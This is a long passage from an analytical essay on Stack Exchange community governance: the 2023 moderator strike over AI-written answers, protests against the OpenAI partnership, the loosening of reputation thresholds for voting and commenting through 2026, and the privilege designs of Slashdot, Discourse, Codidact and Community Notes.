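By 2023 moderators were working under the second version of a written agreement. The company had promised not to discuss individual moderators with the press without their written permission. There were procedures for deciding whether a moderator had broken the agreement and whether moderators should remove a fellow moderator.

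There was no procedure for deciding whether the company had broken its agreement with the moderators. A moderator who thought it had could complain or resign, much as in 2019. Curators had no comparable agreement, although they did most of the closing and editing.

### The instruction on AI-written answers

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a great many AI-written answers appeared on the sites. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025), in *AI Didn’t Start the Fire*, analysed 2,070 messages about the strike that followed and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Contributors told them that many newcomers were posting AI-written answers that they had barely checked, to gain reputation quickly. Moderators made rules against this and suspended people who broke them.

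On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators that, with very narrow exceptions, they could no longer remove an answer for being AI-written and had to decline other members' reports about such answers. The next day it published a policy that differed from the private one, and moderators weren't allowed to reveal the differences.

As moderators understood it, the company believed they were relying on unreliable AI-detection software and driving away newcomers. Moderators replied that they judged posts by other signs. A moderator on the site for system administrators wrote that Stack Overflow's moderators had not relied mainly on a detector, and that most or all had not used one at all.

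Neither side could show how often moderators wrongly accused someone of using AI. If moderators were wrong one time in a hundred, the company was protecting a few people while letting in many bad answers, but if they were wrong one time in three, they were suspending many innocent people. When the dispute ended, the company was still developing a test of how well moderators could recognise AI-written text.

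Ericson thought the policy broke the spirit of the earlier agreements, if not the letter. One former moderator told Wu and colleagues that the same problem wouldn't have caused a strike in 2015, before people lost trust in the company over the Cellio case and other incidents. But Wu and colleagues found some of their interviewees through a chat server that moderators had set up for the strike, so the sample probably leans towards people who supported it.

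### Who went on strike

The strike began on 5 June 2023 with an open letter. The strikers soon also objected that the company had stopped releasing the "data dump", a free public copy of the network's posts. Researchers used it, as did projects that supply the answers to people without internet access. Wu and colleagues date the halt to March in one place and to 7 June in another, perhaps because members noticed it only later. The halt coincided with plans to charge for access to the data.

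DevClass reported that 113 of the network's 538 moderators had signed the letter and that the strikers now also wanted the data releases restored. By 27 June the letter had 1,500 signatories, including 125 current moderators and 20 former moderators or staff, according to *June 5 strike* (2023), a notice on the astronomy site's meta. The total later passed 1,600.

More than three-quarters of moderators hadn't signed, and about nine in ten signatories were neither moderators nor former staff. Moderators started the strike and ran the negotiations, but many curators joined, including SOCVR, a group whose members coordinate their close votes on Stack Overflow.

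Striking moderators stopped handling reports from other members. Other strikers stopped reporting and reviewing posts, and stopped voting. They disagreed about whether to stop posting as well. The volunteers who run Charcoal, which automatically finds and reports spam, switched off its reporting.

IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) quotes Mithical, one of the strike's organisers, as saying that spam often stayed up for half an hour or more. One site that had had almost no moderators for four weeks had more than 500 pending reports. A moderator told Wu and colleagues that Stack Overflow's moderators had the most leverage, because the site's queues would fill up immediately if they stopped work.

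Not every experienced member approved of the strike. One long-time user argued that the sites belong to a company, which is entitled to run them as it likes and isn't beholden to its volunteers. In their letter, the strikers argued that a network relying entirely on volunteers for moderation can't keep mistreating them. The company did have the legal authority to run the sites as it liked, but it had no ready replacement for the volunteers.

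### The terms that ended it

Three representatives elected by the strikers met three from the company on a private chat server. They published an agreement on 2 August. In the polls that followed, moderators voted 50 to 0 to end the strike, SOCVR's members 50 to 3 and the wider group of strikers 130 to 7. The organisers called off the strike on 7 August, after nine weeks.

| Matter | What strikers objected to | What the company agreed to |
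|---|---|---|
| AI-written answers | Moderators could hardly ever remove them | Moderators can remove a post that shows one strong sign of AI use, or several weak ones |
| New rules for the whole network | The company imposed them without listening | Moderators get at least seven business days to comment first |
| Instructions to moderators | Some were secret | A public policy must support any action it requires against other users |
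| Public data | The company had stopped releasing it | A public commitment to keep providing it free |

Stack Exchange formally withdrew the policy. The company's vice-president for community, who had written it, also apologised to moderators who had read it as accusing them of racism, although the negotiated terms hadn't required him to.

The strike almost certainly caused the reversal on AI answers, since the volunteers' earlier objections had failed. Its role in restoring the data releases is less clear, because the company had restored them by 27 June, weeks before any agreement, after protests from people who used the data as well as from strikers.

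The reversal lasted. Futurism noted in an article on the collapse in the number of questions that the ban on AI-written answers was still in force after the company launched its own AI assistant.

The terms for holding the company to its promises were weaker. Under the provisional figures, at least 20% of the 541 moderators had to vote on whether the company had broken the agreement, and 90% of those voting had to agree that it had. If 108 voted, a dozen could clear the company. If the vote went against the company, it had to reverse its action and apologise. Shog9, by then a former employee, called these terms "performative", though he found it encouraging that the company had negotiated them at all.

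### Power over other users

Many of the terms protected volunteers from the company. Some also affected the users whom volunteers judge.

The list of signs that a post was AI-written is secret. The company was willing to publish it, but moderators voted against publication because people could use the list to avoid detection. The vice-president agreed that publishing it would be unwise. The network already hides its methods for detecting voting fraud for the same reason. Still, a newcomer who wrote her own answer and had it removed as AI-written can't see what counted against her, and may not know how to defend herself.

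In *Reshaping platform governmentality*, Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues (2026) also treat the secret list as an important result of the strike. They argue that moderators negotiated for more autonomy, and that the settlement restored discipline on the site through these confidential signs and revised procedures.

The talks also revealed a serious misunderstanding about appeals. Moderators had been telling users with complaints to contact the company, expecting staff to investigate and ask the moderator for an explanation. But the company's internal guidance said that staff should almost never do this, and by default they upheld the moderator's decision. A wrongly suspended user might therefore have appealed without anyone reviewing the suspension.

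Negotiators for both sides approved this account, so it is unusually good evidence of unchecked power over ordinary users. But the company's guidance had caused the problem, and moderators wanted that guidance changed. The company agreed that staff would now look into such complaints and question the moderator if the facts remained unclear. It also agreed to show a warning about the ban on AI content to people who pasted text into the answer box, because many users whom moderators had warned or suspended hadn't known about the ban.

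These findings concern elected moderators, not people who gained powers through points. But reputation did affect how some members treated each other. During the discussion of the settlement, one member told another with a low score that he would have to explain why his opinion was relevant. The low-scoring member replied that he had been active on the meta site for six years before giving up his account. In this one exchange, a member used the score to decide who deserved a hearing, which is not one of the privileges reputation is supposed to bring.

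### The agreement with OpenAI

In May 2024 the company announced a partnership that would give OpenAI access to the site's content and let Stack Overflow use OpenAI's models in its own products. OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* quotes Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, as hoping to "redefine the developer experience" by combining the community, its data and AI.

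Some members objected that the company was sharing their work without their consent. They couldn't delete popular answers, so a few replaced the text with protest messages. One of them, a designer called Ben, tried to replace his highest-rated answers, according to Vumetric's *Stack Overflow suspends user for editing posts in OpenAI protest* (2024). Moderators restored them within an hour and suspended him for seven days.

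They told him in their message that posts become part of contributors' collective work, and that members should remove them only in extraordinary circumstances. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) gives the same reason.

ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* describes other users with similar complaints. The total number of suspensions is unknown because the reports are individual accounts, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* implies a large number. Some protesters claimed a right to delete their work under European data-protection law, but Tom's Hardware considered the restrictions on deletion lawful.

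Moderators had good reason to stop the edits, since a protest message doesn't help a programmer trying to fix an error. As with duplicate questions, the aim of building a library meant putting later readers first. But the decision put moderators on the company's side against the people who had written the answers, less than a year after the strike.

Ben's high-scoring answers were considered too valuable for him to delete, but their scores gave him no say in what happened to them and did not protect him from suspension. Curators could also have restored the text, but only moderators and staff could suspend him.

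The protest edits could hardly have kept the answers from AI developers, because copies were already public in the data releases that the strikers had fought to restore. Several contributors told Wu and colleagues that they didn't mind the company making money from the data, but did mind losing free access to it or AI systems using their work without credit. OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would credit answers it drew from the site.

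The partnership went ahead. The 2023 terms gave moderators time to comment on new rules and promised consultation on changes to the site, but gave volunteers no veto over business deals. The protesters also had little leverage. If an author vandalised ten answers, moderators could undo it in minutes, whereas the 2023 strikers had withheld work that nobody else was ready to do.

### Whether the disputes reduced contributions

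Some of the people Wu and colleagues interviewed said they contributed less to the network during and after the strike and put more effort into personal websites and other projects. Others moved to Codidact, the non-profit alternative that attracted members after Cellio's removal. A few had used both networks since 2019 and left Stack Exchange completely in 2023.

Codidact stayed small, however. One interviewee who had helped set up a site concluded that "communities don't migrate. Communities fragment." Another contributor liked Codidact but stayed with Stack Exchange because nowhere else had as many people giving careful answers.

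These accounts show that the network lost some committed members because of the disputes, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure how many posts it lost. The yearly totals show no obvious effect. Questions rose in the year after Cellio's removal, although the pandemic could have hidden a loss. Question counts are also a poor measure of the damage, because the people most involved in these disputes probably answered and curated far more than they asked.

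The best estimate of ChatGPT's early impact uses data ending in May 2023, so the strike can't have affected it, but the strike could have added to the decline afterwards. If all 1,600 signatories had been writing two answers a week on Stack Overflow and had stopped for good, the site would have lost 3,200 answers a week, roughly a tenth of what it was getting in 2022. The real loss was probably much smaller, since the signatories were spread across the network and many of them resumed their volunteer work.

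Wu and colleagues cite research by Li and Kim, who found that Stack Overflow's heaviest users in particular posted fewer answers after generative AI arrived. Anger at the company might explain part of that decline, but so might a feeling that chatbots had made their help unnecessary. The strike letter lists each signatory's name and signing date, so researchers could compare how signatories' posting changed after the strike with how it changed among equally active members who did not sign.

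## 2023–2026: Powers opened to users without reputation

The 2023 settlement gave moderators time to comment on new rules, but the company still decided how much reputation each privilege required. Over the next three years, it let people with almost no reputation vote, comment and chat, and in 2026 it proposed to stop closing questions.

### Voting with one point

In March 2023 the company asked members what was and wasn't working in the reputation system. In a discussion recorded in Braiam's *Timeline for The Stack Exchange reputation system* (2023), member Karl Knechtel supported taking back points earned from old questions that the site keeps only for historical interest.

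When a user clicked a voting arrow without the privilege to cast that vote, the site recorded the click as private feedback and left the score unchanged. Knechtel reported that about 60% of this feedback on Stack Overflow was positive, compared with more than 90% of votes. Newcomers might be harsher judges than established members, but the feedback makes them look more negative than they were. Members with 15 to 124 points could vote up but not down, so the site counted their upward clicks as votes and their downward clicks as feedback.

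In April 2024 Stack Overflow published a plan to let users with 1 reputation point vote. The company admitted that reputation thresholds, though effective against bad behaviour, had made even basic participation hard. It would first extend voting to 30,000 logged-in users, without telling them about the trial, to see whether voting fraud rose disproportionately. A second phase would invite some anonymous visitors to sign up and vote.

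These would have been ordinary votes, which give the author points, so fraud was a serious risk. Someone with thirty fake accounts could have used each one to vote up ten of their own answers and collected 3,000 points, enough to vote to close questions. The daily cap would have spread this over at least 15 days, but the fraud would still have worked unless somebody noticed it.

The company had first asked for sites to volunteer, but then chose Stack Overflow alone because it wanted enough data to learn something. Stack Overflow's moderators hadn't volunteered, and one complained publicly that other sites had. The moderators also thought their tools couldn't cope with the fraud and that the staff who investigate it were already too busy. A moderator wrote that a couple of colleagues had talked about resigning.

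Other members doubted the reasoning behind the trial. One asked how the company knew that the voting threshold, rather than the poor quality of most new posts, was causing participation to stagnate. Another noticed that a user with 1 point cannot lose any, so beginners could vote down answers without penalty while experts lost a point each time.

The company postponed the trial, and this time the volunteers had not needed to strike. It later said it had paused its earlier attempts because members had raised "very valid concerns" about the risks.

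### How free votes work

In July 2025 the company tried again with a plan for "free votes", which change a post's score but not its author's reputation. The plan gave these votes to the tens of thousands of people who, according to Stack Overflow (2025), tried to vote each month and couldn't.

Each eligible user gets five free votes a week. The allowance refreshes on Sundays, according to a Stack Overflow help page. People with fewer than 15 points can use the free votes to vote up or down. People with 15 to 124 points can already vote up, so they use theirs to vote down.

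| Voter's points | Kind of vote | Change in the author's points | Cost to the voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | Free upvote | None | None |
| 2–14 | Free downvote | None | 1 point on an answer, nothing on a question |
| 15–124 | Ordinary upvote | +10 | None |
| 15–124 | Free downvote | None | 1 point on an answer, nothing on a question |
| 125 or more | Ordinary upvote | +10 | None |
| 125 or more | Ordinary downvote | −2 | 1 point on an answer, nothing on a question |

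A user with 1 point can't vote down an answer, which deals with the objection about free downvotes. Free votes count towards voting badges, but not towards bounties or the automatic posting bans that follow too many badly received questions or answers.

As a result, a post's score and its author's reputation can now move in opposite directions. Suppose three members with full voting rights vote down a newcomer's question, and five beginners give it free upvotes. The page shows a score of +2. The privileged votes alone come to −3, so the newcomer loses 6 reputation points if she has that many to lose, and the software that issues bans also counts the question as −3. If her other questions receive similar votes, the site could ban her from asking even though all of them have positive scores.

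The member cigien, who raised this case, thought it would be poor feedback for someone who needed to improve. Another member, Bryan Krause, replied that the ban should ignore the free votes, or people would open extra accounts and use their votes to escape it. He suggested explaining to the author what was happening. That seems right, since the two members disagreed only about what she should see.

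The reverse can also happen. A question with three ordinary upvotes and five free downvotes shows −2, while its author gains 30 points.

Free votes could also prevent deletion. Members with 20,000 points can vote to delete answers with negative scores. If an answer has two ordinary downvotes and three free upvotes from beginners, its score is +1, so those members cannot vote to delete it. Within a day of the announcement, members asked, among other questions, whether free votes should count when deciding whether an answer can be deleted, and the company was still collecting suggestions.

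The company planned to start with a very small percentage of users in August 2025 and expand gradually. In its recap for November, Stack Overflow reported that all users now had free votes. It said it believes these are one of the most effective ways to encourage new users to come back, but gave no figures on how many came back. It also did not say how many votes staff reversed for abuse, although they had promised to check voting patterns every day.

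If the company chose the first users to get free votes at random, it could test whether the votes encouraged people to return by comparing the share of those users who came back with the share among users still waiting. Comparing people who used their free votes with people who didn't would be misleading, because keen users are more likely both to vote and to return.

The 2024 plan to open ordinary voting to beginners would probably have increased early members' lead in reputation, because a beginner who found a ten-year-old answer helpful could have given its author 10 points. A free vote raises the old answer in the rankings but brings its author no closer to another privilege.

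The help page says that people who use their free votes well might one day receive full voting rights, but that no process for this exists yet. Until one does, they have to earn reputation like everyone else.

### Comments with two points, then one

Stack Overflow had already lowered the reputation needed to comment on other people's posts from 50 points to 2 at the end of May 2025. It published figures on the results in July, making this the best documented of the changes. Members with 2 to 49 points wrote 11,254 comments, or 7.8% of all comments on the site.

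| | 2–49 points | 50 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the member's own posts | 47.6% | 15.6% |
| Comments that somebody flagged | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| Comments deleted by anyone | 15.1% | 12.9% |
| Comments deleted by their author | 8.2% | 8.4% |

Everyone could already comment on their own posts. As one member pointed out, only about 5,900 of the newcomers' comments therefore depended on the lower threshold, and the published rates don't separate those from the rest.

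Other people deleted about 6.9% of the newcomers' comments and 4.5% of established members' comments, so the newcomers' comments were somewhat worse, or at least less welcome. But the most common complaint about both groups was that a comment was no longer needed, which is a request to tidy up rather than a report of abuse.

Moderators' workload increased, with flags on comments rising from 371 a day in the month before the change to 504 a day in the month after. A member calculated that the newcomers' comments drew about 750 flags. Spread over a month, that is 25 a day, or about 19% of the increase. The rest may have come from replies that the newcomers provoked, or from something unrelated.

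The company then announced a test that let users comment with 1 reputation point. It added a CAPTCHA-style challenge for some brand-new accounts and advice on how to comment, and it promised moderators better tools. Members wanted the tools first. Comments are harder to monitor than posts, because someone can leave spam on a page that nobody has visited in years.

They could point to a precedent in Discussions, a separate area that Stack Overflow had opened to everyone. It had little spam at first, but spammers flooded it once they noticed it. According to one member, the problem almost disappeared as soon as the company required 2 points to post there.

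That is an anecdote without a count, but it suggests that even a tiny reputation requirement can help reduce spam. A single upvote or approved edit is enough to reach 2 points, which is a nuisance for someone creating dozens of accounts a day and a minor delay for everyone else. If the purpose is to prevent spam, there is little reason to require 50 points. The anecdote does not support the much higher thresholds, which are meant to select people with good judgment.

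In February 2026, Stack Overflow listed wider access to comments among the past year's changes but didn't give the final threshold. By then it had also opened its public chat rooms to all registered users, who had previously needed 20 points, according to another of its recaps.

### Questions without a single right answer

Opinion questions had been off limits to everyone, including users with hundreds of thousands of reputation points. Stack Overflow invited volunteers to try them in late 2025 and reports that it extended the experiment to all users on 19 February 2026.

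This took away one of the grounds on which curators could close questions, but gave no one a new power. Someone can now ask which of two database libraries is easier to maintain, and a curator who dislikes such questions is supposed to leave it open.

Early results surprised the company by showing that people in the trial mostly wanted detailed explanations, not debates. Staff member Hoid drew a much bigger conclusion from this in *Modernizing curation*, a December 2025 proposal that the site stop closing questions altogether. People would improve posts together in a Workshop, and curators would look after the best ones in an Archive.

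Hoid argued that closing questions suited a busier site. Shog9 had once compared running a community to managing heavy rain on a farm, but Hoid thought the site now had to worry about drought.

Members mostly disliked the proposal, and one later counted 27 considered answers opposing it. Not everyone rejected all of it. In Stack Overflow's *Timeline for Modernizing curation* (2025), the member Michael0x2a found the demand for explanations the most interesting part and wanted the company to welcome questions asking for them as a new category, which wouldn't have required the site to stop closing questions.

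### "No more closing questions"

On 24 February 2026 the company released a trial version of a redesigned site. The announcement also contained the phrase "no more closing questions". Members were angry about this plan and about its placement in the announcement. Briefly's *Stack Overflow abandons redesign beta after criticism*, a summary of a report in The Register, quotes a member who accused the company of burying a fundamental change halfway through a post about design.

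Stack Overflow had presented the redesign as a response to what members wanted, reporting that "site usability" had climbed from 12th to as high as 2nd among the things people most wanted to improve. But usability includes how the pages look, and the comments the company quoted were about clutter and modern screens. These findings support redesigning the pages but are little evidence about whether curators should be able to close questions.

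Jody Bailey replied that week in *I’m Jody, the Chief Product and Technology Officer at Stack Overflow* and admitted that the phrase had confused people. The company still intended to remove unhelpful posts, and deleting questions was "definitely still in scope". It wanted closing to stop being the default response to almost any problem. Bailey argued that many of the tools dated from when the site had to cope with rapid growth, which it no longer did.

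Bailey then asked members which tools they needed and promised that their answers would shape what came next. One of the first commenters on Bailey's post thought it was a bit late to ask, since the company had already damaged the process.

TylerH, an experienced curator, accepted in a reply that people closed questions too readily. But he wrote that removing the close button wouldn't reduce the number of unclear questions, just as testing less for a disease doesn't reduce the number of people who have it. He also suspected that the company had come up with the distinction between closing and deleting afterwards as an excuse, since the original announcement hadn't explained how the new site would remove anything.

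TylerH offered more than twenty alternatives. The company could hide exact scores below −1, so a beginner wouldn't see −15 on her first question. It could let curators attach an unsigned note explaining what was missing, because the standard notices are too general and people who sign their criticism risk harassment. It could also notify curators when someone edits a question they closed, which would address a problem the company had admitted in 2013.

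### A replacement for each reason

The following week, Stack Overflow set out what might replace each reason for closing a question. It described these ideas as thought exercises and asked curators to test them in workshops.

| Reason for closing | Proposed replacement | Curators' main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Needs more focus, or low quality | The question stays open, and people who vote it down choose a reason from a list | Nobody can reliably answer an unclear question |
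| Opinion-based | Curators label the type of question, and readers follow or hide that type | More work sorting posts of little value |
| Duplicate | The older answer appears on the new page, and the asker accepts it or explains why it doesn't help | Askers often can't tell that an answer applies |
| Off-topic | Software suggests better tags or a more suitable site | Other sites usually don't want these questions either |

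The first change could have shifted a lot of power to users with less reputation. Downvoting takes far fewer points than voting to close, so if a downvote with a reason became the site's formal verdict on a weak question, far more people could take part, unless the company set a new threshold. But the question would eventually be deleted if its author never improved it, so the shift in power would also depend on who controlled deletion.

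Curators complained most about how the company had described their work. The company wanted to separate content that doesn't belong on the site from "this isn't a question I am interested in". Several curators replied that lack of interest had never been a valid reason to close anything. According to the highest-scoring answer, the company had confused closing with downvoting. Users downvote a question to warn readers that it may not be worth opening, but they close it to tell the asker that people can't or shouldn't answer it until she changes it.

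That criticism is fair about the rules but less convincing about what curators do, because the company's reviewers had earlier found that a large share of closures for two little-used reasons were mistakes.

The proposal for duplicates would have made the biggest difference to the student whose array question curators closed as a duplicate of an older C++ question. The C++ answer would have appeared under her question. She could have replied that she was writing in C, and someone could have given her an answer that worked without waiting for curators to reopen the question.

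But an asker who is wrong would also say no. One curator estimated that only about one in 3,000 of the questions he had closed about a very common programming error turned out to be different. Another said that people who dispute a duplicate have usually misapplied the answer or have a second bug. Suppose ten of every 100 duplicate closures are mistakes, and all ten of those askers object, along with half of the other 90. Curators would then have to read 55 objections, 45 of them wrong. That is a lot of extra work for volunteers, though it would help ten people who now get no answer.

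Even some critics of the plan admitted that duplicate closures could be unhelpful. One complained that closing a question in favour of a huge general one with more than 50 answers amounts to telling the asker that her answer is in there somewhere. Another had wanted to answer questions that were closed as duplicates, but his answers wouldn't have fitted the older questions.

The other common objection was about unpaid work. A long-serving curator read the whole proposal as a list of tasks for volunteers, including some that curators had refused to do for years, such as explaining their downvotes. He and others also thought the company had already decided, because it described the proposal as early in development while asking whether the idea was good.

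### What survived

The company had planned to launch the new design fully in April 2026 and let users switch back to the old one for a limited time. It dropped that plan and said in the announcement, which Briefly quotes, that it would retire the trial version and remove the button that led to it.

Curators also kept their most disputed power, closing questions. The closure that drove Xie away came in May, three months after the company announced that closing would end. At least one curator, though, no longer believed that anyone listened. When one member wrote that the two sides had reached a stalemate, another replied that people were ending it by leaving.

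While the company was relaxing the reputation requirements for people, it also began using their reputation to help screen what AI agents contribute. In June it opened a trial service where AI programming agents can look up solutions and add their own. According to Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026), the service relies on human reputation, linked through a sign-in account, and on checks by several agents to keep false solutions out.

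### Did opening these powers test the effect of gating?

Critics might hope that the changes would show the effect of the reputation requirements. If the requirements had kept people away, more people should have taken part once they were eased.

However, the company eased the reputation requirements only for voting, commenting and chatting, and none of the changes it carried out lowered the thresholds for closing or deleting questions. Someone who joined in 2026 could express an opinion on other people's posts from the first day, but an established curator could still close her question, and she couldn't vote to reopen anyone else's. So if contributions didn't recover after the changes, that wouldn't show that gating the stronger powers had been harmless.

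The fall in questions would also hide any effect that was not very large. The yearly decline recorded in September 2025 is equivalent to a fall of about 11% a month. If free votes permanently raised the number of questions by 10%, the total would still fall by about 2% in the month they arrived and by 11% in each month after that, so a graph would show only one slightly better month.

By 2026, Stack Overflow also had much less activity for these changes to affect. 虎嗅网's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) reports that the site received about as many questions in the first seven months of the year as it had in two days in 2016. It also reports that members with high reputation were leaving faster. Newcomers who felt more welcome might still give up because nobody was there to answer their questions.

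Around the time Stack Overflow extended free votes, it also introduced a series of emails to guide new users, a new anti-spam tool and the first trial of opinion questions. Its *community products roadmap update november 2025* (2025) scheduled AI Assist, the company's own chatbot, for that December. The emails and free votes were both meant to bring new users back, so if more of them returned that winter, the monthly totals couldn't show which had worked. The chatbot might also have answered some of their questions before they posted them.

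The comment trial comes closest to a real test, because the company measured what newly admitted users did. It shows that members with very few points could comment without causing a collapse in quality, at least for a month. But the company mainly counted comments, which were almost bound to increase once more people could write them. One argument for admitting the newcomers had been that they might go on to post more questions or answers. A member asked whether they had, but the published results didn't cover that, although the company only needed to look up what the same accounts did next.

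## 1999–2026: Designs that limit the advantage of early members

Even after Stack Overflow opened voting and comments to newcomers, a member who stopped posting ten years ago could still vote to close questions, while an equally good member who joined two years ago might not be able to. Other sites have tried to prevent such gaps by making powers temporary, tying them to recent activity, or requiring members to earn each power through the related task. The oldest of these designs dates from 1999, nine years before Stack Overflow.

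### Slashdot: taking turns

Rob Malda founded the technology news site Slashdot and wrote there as CmdrTaco. In *Slashdot Moderation*, CmdrTaco (1999) recalls first handpicking about 25 people to raise and lower the scores of comments. When they couldn't keep up, he added 400 people whose comments the first group had marked as the best. He immediately had to remove several dozen of the 400 for abusing the power. Stack Overflow later chose its curators in much the same way.

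Malda's next system let most regular readers take turns moderating. Every half hour, the software counted the new comments and distributed a matching number of tokens among eligible members. Anyone who collected enough tokens became a moderator, with five points to use within three days. Each point moved a comment up or down by one on a scale from −1 to 5. Unused points expired because Malda didn't want people saving them for a story they felt strongly about. Nobody could moderate and post in the same discussion.

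To be eligible to moderate on Slashdot, members had to be logged in and have at least neutral karma, the site's version of reputation. The software also excluded the newest few thousand accounts, people who rarely visited, and "obsessive compulsive reloaders". This last group were the heaviest users, who would probably gain powers fastest on Stack Overflow.

Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation* compares moderating to jury duty. It also describes a check on moderators, in which members rate randomly selected moderations as fair or unfair. These ratings affect moderators' karma and therefore their chance of serving again. Stack Overflow has no such check on its curators.

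Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analysed two months of Slashdot's logs from the summer of 2003. In that time 24,069 people moderated, and the median moderator did so seven times. Apart from paid staff, nobody moderated more than 164 times, less than 0.06% of all moderations. Nearly 8,000 of the moderators posted no comments during those months.

Even with the work shared this widely, reviewers agreed with 92% of the moderations they checked, though with only 77% of the negative ones. But moderators and reviewers both came from Slashdot's regular readers, so they may have overlooked the same problems. Lampe and Resnick also didn't compare old accounts with new ones. Their figures show that many people shared the power, which makes entrenchment less likely but doesn't rule it out.

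The main drawback was slowness. A typical story received half its comments in just under three hours, but more than 40% of the comments that reached a score of 4 took longer than that to get there. Because each moderator could move a score by only one point, several had to act before readers noticed a good comment. Moderators also left many mistakes uncorrected. When most reviewers considered a moderation unfair, later moderators reversed it only 34% of the time if it was positive and 40% if it was negative.

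Established members kept one advantage, because comments from people with especially high karma could start at a score of 2 instead of 1. About 11% of comments that started at 2 reached the top score, compared with 5% of those that started at 1. People with high karma may write better comments, but the starting score still mattered after Lampe and Resnick adjusted for karma, length and anonymity.

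Slashdot's software caps each member's karma. O'Reilly's *Moderation Configuration Variables*, part of a guide to the software, gives a default maximum of 50 and says members' comments start with a higher score once their karma exceeds 25. A good newcomer can therefore reach the same karma as someone who has been posting for twenty years. Members see only a label for their karma, from "Terrible" to "Excellent", according to Slashdot, so they can't compete for a higher number.

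### Discourse: status that lapses

After leaving Stack Overflow, Jeff Atwood helped found Discourse, which makes forum software. The software gives each member a trust level from 0 to 4. Atwood (2018) explains in *Understanding Discourse Trust Levels* that members reach level 1 after about ten minutes of reading. To reach level 2, they must visit on 15 different days, post a few replies, and give at least one "like" and receive at least one. Members keep both levels even if they stop visiting.

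Level 3 depends only on the last 100 days. To qualify under the usual settings, members must have visited on half of those days, replied in ten discussions, read a quarter of the new posts up to a cap, and received 20 likes from several different people. They can then rename and recategorise discussions, and the software immediately hides a brand-new user's post if they report it as spam.

Discourse checks activity every day and demotes anyone who has fallen below about 90% of the requirements for level 3, according to its guide. Ruth would have lost that level within weeks of leaving. Omar could reach it in 100 days, and her old posts would give her no advantage over him.

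However, people can also lose the level by taking an ordinary holiday. Someone who visits every second day has visited on 50 of the last 100 days. After 12 days away, she has 44 visits, one fewer than the 45 she needs. In *Forum trust levels*, a discussion on the Privacy Guides forum, a member called the rule "a bit like a dark-pattern", meaning a design that pushes people into doing what they otherwise wouldn't. In *User rank should be a little more forgiving and give more insight*, another member proposed requiring visits on 60% of days to gain the level but removing it only below 40%, which would let someone who had just qualified take a month off.

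Discourse has since relaxed the rule. In February 2026, its *Small Update to Meta Trust Level 3 Requirements* said that some thoughtful contributors to the company's own forum were missing level 3 because they hadn't read enough. In April, its *Default changes for trust level 3 requirements* announced a similar change for other forums. On the busiest ones, the old cap had required members to read 20,000 posts in 100 days, or 200 a day. The new cap is 2,000, or 20 a day. Members who earn the level will also keep it for at least 100 days instead of 14.

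These changes suggest that the old requirements partly measured how much spare time people had. A rule based on recent activity can favour students and the unemployed over busy experts, just as a rule based on lifetime points favours people who joined early. Atwood's post, which the company updated in December 2025, acknowledges that the visiting requirement is often too high. It also says the company believes the system has been a success, but gives no figures on whether forums that use it are better run.

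Expiry also doesn't apply to the strongest powers. Members need level 4 to close discussions or edit everyone's posts, and staff grant that level by hand, so a forum's founders could give it to their friends indefinitely.

### Codidact: earning each power at its own task

Codidact, a rival to Stack Exchange, also began by tying privileges to reputation thresholds. *How much reputation is enough reputation* (luap42, 2020) lists 250 points for closing questions, 500 for editing and 1,000 for deleting. Codidact then replaced the thresholds with "abilities", which members earn through related work. Its announcement, *Coming soon*, argues that nobody should gain powers because an answer "hit the Reddit jackpot".

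Members can edit posts directly once reviewers have accepted enough of their suggested edits. To vote on closing a question, they need well-received posts and a history of problem reports that moderators agreed with.

Catija, a Stack Overflow staff member, supported the same idea in a comment included in *Timeline for If more users could vote, would they engage more* (2023), saying that the site held back "known-good editors" while letting people with plenty of reputation edit freely even if they had never edited before. Research on Stack Overflow's suggested edits also supports this idea, as people whose earlier suggestions had been accepted were more likely to have later ones accepted.

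Codidact calculates whether someone has done enough from the numbers of successes and failures. The rule in Codidact's *The technical design behind Abilities* is equivalent to

score = (successes + 2) / (successes + failures + 4)

Suppose a community requires a score of 0.9 for editing. Someone with no rejected edits needs 16 accepted ones, because 18/20 is 0.9. Someone with one rejection needs 25, because 27/30 is 0.9. Each rejection adds nine to the number of accepted edits needed. Ruth's 200 answers don't count towards editing, so she and Omar need the same number of accepted edits.

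Monica Cellio, whose dismissal by Stack Exchange had led some members to join Codidact, thinks the rule is too harsh. *We need to talk about Abilities* (Cellio, 2024) describes active members who still lacked an ability because of something like one declined report two years earlier, despite dozens of accepted ones since. She proposed requiring a certain number of successes within one period and allowing only a few failures within another, so that old mistakes would stop counting.

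Another member in *We need to talk about Abilities* rejected the whole principle. He had written 36 answers on Codidact's physics site and had more than twice as much reputation as anyone else there, but he still needed approval to edit after making 21 edits. He argued that someone who writes good posts can recognise a good post. That seems reasonable for correcting spelling but less convincing for closing questions, which he thought required more careful selection because even experienced people disagree about it.

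When Codidact introduced abilities, it didn't let high-reputation members keep their old powers automatically, because it found that too complicated. The new system still favours early members. Young communities can start with low requirements and raise them later, and a founder who qualified under the low requirement keeps the ability because the software never rechecks it. On Stack Overflow's network, the same founder would lose the power when the site left its trial stage, so Codidact protects early members more in this respect.

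### Community Notes: agreement between opponents

Community Notes, originally called Birdwatch, lets users of X (formerly Twitter) add context to misleading posts. Contributors rate one another's notes, and X shows a note publicly only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

The software infers those points of view from past ratings. In simplified form, it tries to explain each rating as

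rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for people liking notes that suit their side. The software then scores the note on the remaining helpfulness, which is high only if people rated the note better than their viewpoints would predict. Twitter calls this "bridging-based ranking".

For example, 100 raters might be split into a side of 80 and a side of 20. Note A appeals to 90% of the larger side and 10% of the smaller, so 74 people find it helpful. Note B appeals to 60% of each side, so 60 people do. A simple majority vote would favour A, while bridging would favour B. Even if most of the 80 had joined first, they couldn't use their numbers alone to get notes published.

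This protection covers only disagreements that the software detects. If its viewpoint scale mainly separates left from right, early members from both sides could still outvote newcomers on issues that divide people by how long they have been members.

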